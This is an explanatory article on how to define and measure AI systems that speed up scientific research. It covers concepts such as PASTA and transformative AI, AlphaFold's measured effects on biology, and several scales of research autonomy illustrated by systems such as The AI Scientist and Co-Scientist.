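# AI Systems That Autonomously Accelerate Scientific and Engineering Research: Definitions, Thresholds and Measurement

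## What a research-accelerating AI system is

A research-accelerating AI system is an AI system, or a set of them, that does enough of the work of research, in enough fields of science, engineering and medicine, to make progress noticeably faster than people could alone. This work includes choosing questions, reading what others have found, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. Computers have helped with parts of it for decades, but the idea that AI could do this much of it is newer.

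There is no generally agreed definition of a research-accelerating AI system. This matters most to forecasters, because a prediction that such a system will exist by some year means little until the forecaster says what event would make it true. It also matters to AI companies. Some have adopted safety frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds, so they need a way to tell when a model has crossed one.

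In a large survey of AI researchers, forecasts differed widely depending on how the question was worded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together. However, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations, a gap of about 70 years. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found gaps of more than 60 years. The surrounding text may explain part of the difference. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed a series of questions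 on particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. A report that quotes 2047 as the researchers' view therefore needs to state what they were asked about.

### The basic terms

Many of the systems that now do research are built around a language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text to read and write language, including computer code. On its own, a language model takes an input and returns an output. An AI agent is a language model, or a similar model, with added software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how this software lets an agent make plans, act on them and pursue a goal with much less human oversight. For example, a researcher can ask a language model how to analyse a set of data, or give the data to an agent and come back later for the analysis.

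A benchmark is a standard test, usually with a numerical score, that compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks.

The steps of a research project vary by field, but most projects share a core. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists the core steps as forming hypotheses, deducing their consequences, designing and running experiments, interpreting the results and revising beliefs. For example, a biologist might suspect that a certain gene in yeast produces a certain enzyme. If that is right, yeast without the gene should grow poorly unless it receives the substance that the enzyme helps to make. The biologist grows yeast with and without the gene, measures the growth, and then keeps, changes or drops the hypothesis, which determines what to try next. Someone also has to decide beforehand that the gene is worth studying, read the earlier work on it, and write up the result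 afterwards so that others can check it.

AI research and development, the work of making better AI systems, is one field of research among many. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into steps like those in other fields: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment here mostly means writing and debugging code and preparing data. Running one can be as simple as starting a program, though a large training run may need people to watch many machines for signs of failure. Chan and colleagues count safety and security research as part of the field, alongside research on making systems more capable.

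Writers on AI give AI research special attention because it produces better AI, which could then do more research. But AI research is not representative of science as a whole, because its experiments often run entirely on computers, while a yeast biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

### PASTA

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave the idea one of its best-known names in 2021. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, as AI that could "essentially automate all of the human activities" involved in making science and technology advance faster.

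The definition reflects Karnofsky's argument that innovation is limited by a shortage of minds to produce new ideas. Today's computers contribute to innovation but cannot do everything needed to have new ideas, so progress depends on people, and the human population grows only so fast. PASTA would remove that limit because software can copy itself and run the copies at different speeds. Some of its ideas would be for better or cheaper PASTA systems, which would produce more ideas in turn, and this loop could lead to an explosion of scientific and technological progress.

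The argument depends on the premise that minds are the scarce input. If a project is waiting for a clinical trial or for a telescope to be built, a thousand extra minds may save little time. They might find a way to do without the trial or the telescope, but that is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

PASTA could consist of several AI systems, and Karnofsky expected them to learn different roles. Some would write papers, and others would design manufacturing processes or criticise the designs. "Manager" systems would divide up the work, and "judge" systems would check papers for errors and original ideas, which would make it easier to train the systems that write them. He expected companies to build many products for their own reasons, rather than as one deliberate project, until some set of those products could do everything in research that had once required a person. This makes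 the arrival of PASTA hard to date, because there may be no launch to mark it and people may only notice later that the set is complete.

Karnofsky chose a new term partly to avoid the debate over "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. He thought something narrower would be enough to change the course of history. Systems that could discover drugs and design computer chips, but could not teach ten-year-olds or negotiate a divorce, might count as PASTA but would not be AGI. PASTA may also require more than AGI in one respect, because "all of the human activities" could include manual work, such as repairing a laboratory instrument, which is not purely cognitive. Karnofsky's own examples are mostly desk work, such as reading papers and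 writing instructions for new experiments, so it is unclear whether the definition covers manual work.

PASTA was Karnofsky's main candidate for "transformative AI", a wider term that he defined as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". The Industrial Revolution was his most recent example of a change on that scale. Unlike PASTA, which is defined by what the AI can do, transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world.

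### Are these ideas too vague to forecast?

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), Karnofsky gave a chance of more than 10% that something close enough to PASTA to count as transformative would exist by 2036, rising to about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. One objection is that nobody could say for certain whether such a forecast had come true. Forecasters who keep score rely on resolution criteria, which are written rules for judging later whether the event happened, and the phrase "a qualitatively different future" does not provide any.

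A more formal definition of transformative AI, as AI that "precipitates" a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, also has a problem. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, imagines that the AI of 2025, with no further improvement, would take ten years to bring about such a transition, while the AI of 2026 would take one year. The 2026 AI would finish first and so precipitate the transition, but the 2025 AI was also capable of it, so it is unclear in which year transformative AI arrived. Some forecasters believe that existing AI would eventually transform the world, and on one reading of the definition they should say that transformative AI is already here. One could even argue that ordinary software qualifies, since the world economy grew by a larger factor in the eighty years after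 1940 than in the eighty years usually assigned to the Industrial Revolution, and computers contributed a good deal to that growth.

The definition of PASTA is more specific, since it at least identifies the work that AI would have to do. But it doesn't specify how large the speed-up would be, which could be 10% or a hundredfold, or how quickly the change would come. Scientists have been handing work to machines for a long time, especially calculation, without an explosion in the rate of discovery. Machines could take over the last human tasks just as gradually, a few each year. Karnofsky predicted that full automation would produce a dramatic acceleration, and he may be right, but the definition does not guarantee it.

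Scholars had noticed this difficulty before the term PASTA existed. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposed distinguishing levels of transformation, arguing that this would help people plan for advanced AI. *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk*, from the extreme-risk research group Convergence Analysis, instead calls transformative AI well defined in the existing literature and a useful milestone because it directs attention to AI's effects on society. The term does seem useful for that reason, but it is harder to accept that it is well defined when one careful reader can date the same event to two different years.

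In answer to this complaint, Karnofsky agreed that there is no measure of "transformativeness" to plot on a chart, and reported that AI researchers he knew would look at the same new result and disagree about whether it was huge or minor. He proposed to forecast from underlying quantities such as the size and cost of AI models, much as an observer can predict that water warmed from 70 to 150 degrees Fahrenheit will boil at 212, although it shows no bubbles yet. But that prediction relies on already knowing the boiling point. In a 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher makes this point about a popular trend, the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Even if the trend continued perfectly, nobody knows what length of task would correspond to AGI.

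Ord nevertheless defends vague concepts. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he imagines hikers climbing a mountain that rises into the clouds. The air thickens gradually, so they can't say at which step they entered the cloud. But "inside the cloud" was still a useful idea when they planned the route, because it gave them a reason to bring ropes. Ord accepts that such ideas lose much of their value near the boundary, and he thinks the concept of AGI is already getting "a bit misty". His own loose threshold for transformative AI is AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for reaching it is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

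A more precise question also has drawbacks. Forecasters sometimes estimate when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do remotely. That is much easier to check, but the answer may depend on how many of those jobs customers or the law would reserve for people, which has little to do with research.

So the objection limits how the idea can be used but does not refute it. Vague terms were adequate in 2021 for deciding whether to prepare for automated research at all, but they are a poor basis for comparing one person's forecast of 2030 with another's of 2045. They get worse as AI systems do more of the work and people begin to argue over whether the event has already happened. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that a good target for forecasts should track something people care about, be easy to forecast and, perhaps, depend only on the properties of the AI. For research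 these aims conflict, because people care about faster progress, which depends on laboratories, budgets and regulators as well as on the AI.

### Breadth, autonomy and acceleration

Research-accelerating AI systems can be described by their breadth, autonomy and acceleration. Breadth is the range of fields and project steps in which a system can do research. Autonomy is the share of research decisions and actions it takes without human direction. Acceleration is the gain in the pace of progress. The acceleration factor measures this gain as the pace with the AI divided by the pace in a stated baseline without it. Suppose a field used to produce ten useful results a year and now produces twenty with AI. If it would have stayed at ten without AI, the factor is 2. If better instruments would have raised it to sixteen anyway, the factor is 1.25.

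Recent surveys of the field warn against treating breadth as proof of autonomy. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) asks for a "conservative distinction" between the two. The distinction is needed because, according to *ASI-Bench* (2026), a system may carry out a long chain of research steps after people have chosen the objective, method or experimental procedure. A program called The AI Scientist, for example, generated ideas for machine-learning experiments, ran the experiments and wrote the papers, but it relied on templates that people provided.

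A system can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, a general-purpose language model used as an assistant has breadth, because a chemist and an astronomer can both use it to search the literature, write code, analyse data and draft a manuscript. But if they direct every step, the model has almost no autonomy, and if checking its output takes as much time as the model saves, it does not speed up their research.

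The robot scientist Adam was autonomous in that people did not have to direct it from one experiment to the next. According to King, it represented rival hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, carried out the experiments with laboratory robots, interpreted the data and revised the probability of each hypothesis. But it worked in only one small area of biology, where a single robot could do little to speed up science as a whole.

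A tool can accelerate research without being broad or autonomous. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, so a biologist can often look up a protein's predicted shape before deciding whether to spend time determining it in the laboratory. People chose the problem AlphaFold solves and decide what to do with its predictions.

There are still good reasons to expect breadth, autonomy and acceleration to rise together. If a system covers only some of the research steps, people must do the rest, and the slowest step limits the project's speed. A system that needs instructions at every step can work no faster than people can give them, so the shortage of minds that Karnofsky describes again limits progress. The definition of PASTA requires nearly maximal breadth and autonomy but does not specify an acceleration factor.

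Acceleration is the hardest part of the definition to measure. Testers can establish breadth by giving a system tasks from many fields, and they can judge autonomy from a record of who made which decision. To measure acceleration, they also have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without the AI. Chan and colleagues point out that rising benchmark scores are not enough to show how much a system speeds up research, because it is unclear how directly they translate into productivity once the system has to fit into real work.

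## How general research systems differ from tools such as AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the clearest example of an AI that speeds up research without doing most of what researchers do. It is also unusually easy to study because it took over one well-defined task on a known date, and economists have since had time to measure how research changed afterward.

### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), experimentally determined shapes are public for about 130,000 distinct proteins, less than 0.1% of those with a known sequence. Predicting the shape from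 the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence using a neural network, a program that learns from examples. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The software first searches databases for related proteins from other organisms and lines up their sequences with the one in question. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein often change together over the course of evolution, so positions that vary together are probably close to each other. If a similar protein already has an experimental structure, the network can use that too.

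The network then works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain. The network repeatedly uses each table to update the other. Some updates take amino acids three at a time, because the distances have to be consistent. If A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. A second part of the network uses the tables to build a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. It outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens, along with a confidence score for each amino acid. A chain of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

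The evidence for AlphaFold's accuracy comes from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers use structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, so entrants cannot know the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 placed the backbone of the chain with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. Jumper and colleagues also report that accuracy falls substantially when the databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that the network does worse on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other proteins.

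People did the rest of the research. Biologists had identified protein folding as an important problem decades earlier. Experimenters had produced the training data, which came from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of solved structures. DeepMind's researchers chose the representation, including the two tables and the movable rigid pieces. They also chose how to measure success in training, mainly by the distance between the predicted and experimental positions of the atoms. The CASP organisers chose the measure for the contest. AlphaFold 2 cannot decide that another question about proteins, such as how they move, is more worth answering.

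### What AlphaFold changed

In July 2021 DeepMind released its first 365,000 predicted structures, which covered almost all human proteins. A year later it added predictions for nearly every known protein, and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* now give a total of over 241 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024), more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold.

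Those figures measure how widely AlphaFold spread, not how much more biology got done. Hill and Stein's study is the best on the second question because it has a convincing comparison group. They reasoned that a predicted structure adds little if a protein already has an experimental one, so they compared proteins that had an experimental structure before the first release (about 8% of the 546,646 in their sample) with those that did not. They counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers that reported structures. Before the release, research on both groups had grown at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16–25% relative to the others, depending on how they counted papers, and the gap reached 35–40% by 2024.

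This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, but it does not measure how much faster biology moved. The estimate is relative, so some of the rise could come from biologists shifting attention away from better-known proteins. The rise also starts from a low base, since proteins with an experimental structure had earlier attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers on average as those without one. Only about 2% of protein papers cited any of the main AlphaFold papers by 2024, which seems low if AlphaFold caused the whole shift. Hill and Stein suspect that many users do not cite it. The citation rate was about 50% higher for papers on previously unsolved proteins, which fits their explanation.

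Structural biologists, who determine the shapes of proteins, continued their experiments after AlphaFold's release and published new structures at about the same rate, but many of them used AlphaFold to do it. The most common way of working out a structure from X-ray data needs a similar structure as a starting point, and AlphaFold could supply one when no experimental structure was available. Among X-ray structures solved this way that had no close experimental relative and whose starting point was reported, more than half had used an AlphaFold prediction by the end of the period.

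Hill and Stein also looked for an effect on early drug research, using published tests of whether candidate drugs act on a given protein. They found no shift towards the newly predicted proteins, though the estimate is imprecise and companies keep much of this testing private. They tentatively suggest that before chemists look for a drug that binds to a protein, they need to know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease, as well as its shape. AlphaFold cut one task from months to minutes, but basic research that could use the result shifted by tens of per cent, and early drug research had not measurably changed after three years.

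Studies of individual researchers have found modest effects on the number of papers they publish. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found no change in how much they published but a 10% rise in citations to their new projects. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 published 2.5% more papers and submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate. The higher submission rate may partly reflect more productive laboratories adopting the tool sooner, a difference that the statistical controls may not fully remove. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, acknowledges support from Google DeepMind.

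Studies also disagree about whether AlphaFold led structural biologists to work on less familiar proteins. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. Where it predicts the whole chain with high confidence, the number of experimental structures rose by 41%, but the growth came from proteins that already had one. The number of first structures did not increase, and the new ones were more often of proteins similar to familiar ones. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, looked at the whole field and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2. Hill and Stein's result does not settle the disagreement because it concerns other kinds of protein research. Biologists could be studying the functions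 of unfamiliar proteins more often while structural biologists return to familiar ones.

### King's four classes

AlphaFold belongs at one end of a classification that King proposed in August 2026. It has four classes of scientific AI.

| Class | What it does | What separates it from the class above |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assistant | Helps with research activities, such as searching the literature or making predictions, under close human direction | |
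| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out computational research in many steps | It works out the steps towards a goal |
| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments in a defined area | It works with physical materials, and each result helps determine the next experiment |
| AI Scientist | Forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them | It tries to explain what it observes, and does not only search for a better result |

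The classes overlap and do not form a ranked sequence. A self-driving laboratory can run on a simple optimisation program and be much less versatile than an agentic system that does no physical experiments. An AI Scientist may do all its experiments on a computer, so it does not have to be a laboratory first. King also changes the classes within his survey. He lists prediction among the jobs of an assistant, but when he reviews existing systems he drops the assistant class and makes predictive AI a separate class, with AlphaFold as the main example.

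A system's name does not reliably indicate its class. King classifies The AI Scientist as an agentic system because its findings were mostly incremental and stayed close to the code it started from.

### Why a prediction tool is not a researcher

King writes that a predictive model does not become an AI Scientist "merely because its predictions are scientifically valuable". The argument behind this can be set out in four premises:

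1. A researcher does a substantial part of a connected cycle, from forming hypotheses to revising them after a test.
2. A prediction tool answers one kind of question, using data, a representation and a measure of success that people have chosen.
3. Answering that question, however accurately, leaves most of the cycle to someone else.
4. The value of an answer depends on what people can do with it, and not on how much of the cycle the tool carried out.

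It follows that a prediction tool is not a researcher, however valuable its predictions.

A discovery about fertilisation in zebrafish, described by Hill and Stein, shows how research is divided between AlphaFold and the scientists who use it. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, that was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a sperm protein whose role in reproduction had been unknown. This led the team to hypothesise that three sperm proteins join together and recognise Bouncer, which they then confirmed by experiment. The prediction may have been indispensable, but Pauli's team posed the question, interpreted the structure and tested the hypothesis.

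The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Many researchers work on one step of a problem that someone else chose. Structural biologists built careers on determining the shapes of proteins, and some won Nobel Prizes for a single structure. It seems arbitrary to call this work research when a person does it but not when AlphaFold does.

The best reason for calling AlphaFold a tool rather than a researcher is that it produces the same kind of result without doing the same job. A person who determines a protein's structure has to get the protein to form crystals, work out why an attempt failed and judge whether the data can be trusted. AlphaFold avoids the need for those decisions. But a tool can make a good deal of research unnecessary, so classifying a system as a tool is no reason to expect it to have a small effect on scientific progress.

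Each structure AlphaFold predicts is a hypothesis about a protein, but AlphaFold can't form other kinds of hypotheses, design tests or revise its predictions in light of the results. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) describes successes like AlphaFold's as essentially computational. It suggests a stricter standard, which requires a new concept that people could understand and build on, as they did with natural selection. That standard would exclude AlphaFold, but also most working scientists, who never produce such a concept.

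### Hard cases

Although narrow, Adam, the yeast robot, meets the four premises' standard for a researcher. Yeast carries out some reactions whose enzymes biologists could not match to a gene, and Adam's task was to find those genes. King, Peter and Courtney report that Adam designed and started more than 100 experiments a day and took over 10,000 measurements, while technicians only brought supplies and removed waste. It tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes and confirmed 12, according to Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) checked Adam's conclusions with their own experiments. But people had given Adam its background knowledge and the logical language for its hypotheses, so it could not have investigated an unrelated subject such as the weather.

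Eve, King's second robot, is harder to classify. To search for drugs, it first tests a library of compounds and retests the promising ones. It then fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, uses the model to choose new compounds, tests those and improves the model. Eve found that triclosan, an ingredient of toothpaste, blocks an essential mechanism in malaria parasites. The 2015 paper that introduced Eve, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, calls it a "Robot Scientist", but King now treats it as the first self-driving laboratory. Which label fits depends on whether a statistical model counts as a hypothesis. Unlike Adam, which tested rival explanations, Eve mainly looked for compounds that worked and could succeed without explaining why they did.

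AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for algorithms. Language models propose changes to a computer program, the system runs each new version, and a scoring program rates the result. The best versions become the starting points for further changes. DeepMind applied it to open problems in mathematics, scheduling work in data centres and designing computer chips. It is far broader than AlphaFold because a program can represent solutions to many kinds of problem. But people have to choose each problem and provide a way to score the answers automatically. A mathematician can often do that in an afternoon, but a biologist who wants to know why a drug stops working in some patients can't, because finding out what would count as a good answer is part of the research. AlphaEvolve is therefore closer to the robot scientist Eve than to Adam, since it uses each result to guide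 its next attempt but can only do so on problems that already have a numerical measure of success.

A large collection of narrow tools could cover many fields without being a general research system. If a company offered the best program for predicting protein structures, the best for forecasting the weather and a hundred others like them, scientists in every field would benefit. But they would still have to choose the tools, connect the results and do any work the tools didn't cover. Hill and Stein's finding on drug research suggests how much work that can be. The individual tools do not have to be general, though. King pictures an AI Scientist as a federation of interacting modules, and Karnofsky allowed PASTA to consist of several systems. A collection can qualify as a whole if software, rather than people, connects the modules, detects when none of them fits the problem and finds another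 way forward.

A general agent that calls AlphaFold may, like most biologists, have no special ability to predict protein shapes, and may look them up in the same database biologists use. ChemCrow, an early example of this approach, connected a language model to specialist chemistry software. Such an agent can still do research, depending on which decisions it makes. A script that runs AlphaFold on every protein in a list only adds speed, whereas an agent does a researcher's work if it picks one protein because it might explain an earlier result and then designs an experiment to find out.

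A general research system that uses AlphaFold also has to identify when not to rely on it. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, which may differ from its shape when a drug is attached. An agent that treated every confident prediction as fact would sometimes base a project on an error. The agent's breadth would also depend partly on the specialized tools available, because in a field without a good predictor it would have to build one or manage without.

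### How much breadth is enough?

King calls breadth "generality" but does not say how broad a system's range has to be. Counting fields does not help much, because the count depends on where one draws the boundaries. For example, structural biology, biochemistry and cell biology could be three fields or one.

A system's breadth should be judged by what it does, not by where people use its results. Hill and Stein sorted papers on proteins into six large categories, including gene expression, disease and how proteins interact, and found a shift towards previously unsolved proteins in five of them. Use across many areas of research doesn't make AlphaFold a broad system, just as it doesn't make a microscope one.

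A better guide to breadth is how different the fields are, especially in how researchers check their results. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but an engineer may have to build and test a prototype, and a medical researcher may have to follow patients for years. A system that works in ten branches of machine learning has shown less breadth than one that works in mathematics, chemistry and medicine.

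Medicine alone covers a wide range of work. To develop a drug, researchers first find a protein that matters in a disease and a molecule that acts on it, then test the molecule in animals and in clinical trials. The whole process typically takes 10 to 15 years. A system that could do only the early stages would cover a good deal of biology and chemistry but little of the work needed to show that a medicine is safe to prescribe.

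How much adaptation a system needs for each new field matters as much as the range of fields it can work in. AlphaFold 2 was a complete redesign of the first AlphaFold, although both addressed the same problem. King and his colleagues built a second robot to move from research on yeast genes to research on drugs. AlphaEvolve needs a new scoring program for each problem, and a general agent may need only new instructions and access to the right instruments. If specialists have to spend a year preparing a system for each new field, the breadth belongs to the specialists rather than the system. A definition cannot require that a system need no preparation, because people need some too. It would also be reasonable not to count preparation the system does itself, such as reading the literature or writing analysis software.

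The individual human scientist is an awkward standard for the breadth of a research system. King judged in August 2026 that no existing system matched "the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist", but most first-rate scientists spend their careers in one or two fields. Science is broad because it has many scientists, and an AI system that accelerates research could be broad in the same way, as a set of specialists that together cover the same fields as a research community.

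A forecaster who needs a definite criterion could require a general system to do substantial research in at least one mathematical field, one laboratory science, one branch of engineering and one branch of medicine, with no more preparation for each than a new member of a human team would get. Any such list is partly arbitrary. This one would exclude a system that did only AI research, even though that system might build another that meets the criterion.

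## How much of the research a system does without people

A system can work in many fields and still need a person to approve every step. According to *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), recent surveys have largely switched from sorting research systems into automated and not automated to using graded levels. But the surveys define these levels differently and can place the same system at very different levels.

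### King's six levels

King proposes a scale from 0 to 5 that describes how much people intervene in the research.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or conversions that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Completes one bounded task, such as analysing data or retrieving literature | Define the task, provide the inputs and interpret the result |
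| 2: Workflow autonomy | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model, within a fixed question and a fixed range of experiments | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits |
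| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them, combines the results and reports conclusions within a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended autonomy | Identifies important problems, invents concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes | Do not intervene in the process of discovery |

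Suppose a company wants a better electrolyte, the material that carries ions between a battery's electrodes. At level 1, a program predicts how well each material on a list will conduct ions. At level 2, it also suggests materials to make, and a chemist picks some, makes them and enters the measurements. At level 3, a robot makes and measures the materials, and each result determines what it makes next, but a chemist has already chosen the family of materials and the property to improve. A level 4 system might detect that conductivity drops where crystals meet and design a study to find out why. A level 5 system could conclude that something other than the electrolyte limits battery performance and work on that instead.

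Level 3 is the first at which a project can continue overnight with nobody choosing the next experiment.

### Two other scales

*AutoResearch AI* uses five levels, based on who controls the work and who has authority to accept its results. At L0 people do everything, and at L1 AI helps with bounded tasks such as summarising papers. At L2 the AI carries out substantial parts of the research, but people decide whether the results are valid. At L3 the AI leads and people deal with exceptions. At L4 ordinary research no longer needs people, although institutions may still audit it. To move from L2 to L3, a system has to choose which directions to continue and reject the weak ones without people routinely checking. Automating a longer series of steps is not enough. The survey treats L3 as a frontier that current systems have not properly reached.

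*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) assigns levels according to what a system's paper and released code show. L0 and L1 cover assistants that people direct. An L2 system completes one stage of research by itself, and an L3 system links several stages. An L4 system works in a closed loop, in which the results of one step determine the next. The paper divides L4 into "mechanical" loops, in which the system runs again or adjusts its work in response to an internal score, and "validated" loops, in which it revises a hypothesis because of an outside check, such as a physical measurement. It treats L5, open-ended research, as an aspiration.

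The two surveys give different levels to The AI Scientist, the paper-writing program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, although no current system clearly ranks above it in either survey. *AutoResearch AI* puts it at L2 because people still have to judge whether its papers are valid and new. Ding and colleagues put it at L4, in the mechanical group, because it makes new plans in response to its numerical results. The levels differ because the first scale depends on who vouches for the conclusion and the second on whether results guide the next step, not because the surveys disagree about how the program works. A program can use its results to choose each next step and still reach an unsound conclusion.

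*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes each system using four questions rather than a single number: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work and recovers from failures, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, shows why the last question needs a separate answer. It chose and ran experiments and made dozens of compounds, but Ding and colleagues note that later critics questioned how it had identified them. Answers to the four questions are more informative than a single level, though forecasters would find them harder to turn into a threshold.

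### Autonomy, ability and merit

A more autonomous system is not necessarily better at research, because its developer can change its autonomy without changing its ability. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, and define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action, or let a weak one run unattended.

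"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its capability. It describes five versions of an imaginary agent, all with the same model, tools and computer, and all asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In the least autonomous version, the user is an "operator" who plans the project and asks the agent for help along the way. As autonomy increases, the user becomes a "collaborator" who shares the work, then a "consultant" whom the agent asks for guidance, and in the last two versions only approves or observes. The agent may be able to plan the whole project in every version, but in the first it leaves the planning to the user. Conversely, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do very little, but it could process sums all day without supervision.

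A system's level of autonomy is also separate from the scientific merit of its work. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. He wants developers to report autonomy separately from capability, generality, reliability and the importance of the discoveries.

How much autonomy is worth granting a system depends partly on its ability, since a poor agent left to run for a month would produce useless results. *AutoResearch AI* accounts for this by reserving L3 for systems that produce scientifically credible results without step-by-step checking, so a developer cannot reach L3 just by removing the need for human approval. This makes its levels more relevant to whether research will speed up, because checking takes people's time. The drawback is that a system could move up this scale by becoming more reliable,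 with no change in its design, whereas King's scale separates autonomy from ability.

### Three systems and the people around them

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a program that does machine-learning research, where the experiments run on a computer. A user names a subfield, and the program generates ideas, searches the literature and discards ideas too close to published work. It then writes and runs code, takes notes on the results, writes a paper and reviews it. One version starts from code people wrote, while the other writes its own code and tries many variations, using the best result of each stage as the starting point for the next.

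Lu and colleagues tested the second version on a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave it the workshop's broad theme, the limitations of deep learning, and it generated ideas, experiments and papers. At each stage they picked the most promising outputs by hand, and they eventually chose three papers to submit. They selected for relevance to the workshop, code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea, and correct formatting, but did not modify the work itself. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones. One of the three papers scored an average of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

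Sakana AI described the submissions as "unedited, fully AI-generated papers". This is accurate, since choosing among papers is not editing them, but a reader could easily miss how much choosing people did. Within a single run, this version fits King's level 4, because it formed its own questions within a broad field. The project as a whole looks more like level 2, because people selected at every stage. The submissions date from 2025, and Lu and colleagues found that newer models produced better papers, at least according to the program's own automated reviewer.

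Google designed Co-Scientist to keep people involved. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents built on the language model Gemini. Some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise them, rank them in a tournament and revise them. Scientists set the goal, can add their own ideas, and decide what to test in the laboratory.

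In one project, Co-Scientist looked for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists saw 30 of its top-ranked candidates and chose five, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to find candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against the disease, without expert feedback while it worked. Experts still reviewed its list and chose three drugs to test. One of them, KIRA6, inhibited one line of leukaemia cells at about an eighteenth of the concentration needed to inhibit non-leukaemia control cells, but two of the other three leukaemia lines were less sensitive to the drug than the control cells were.

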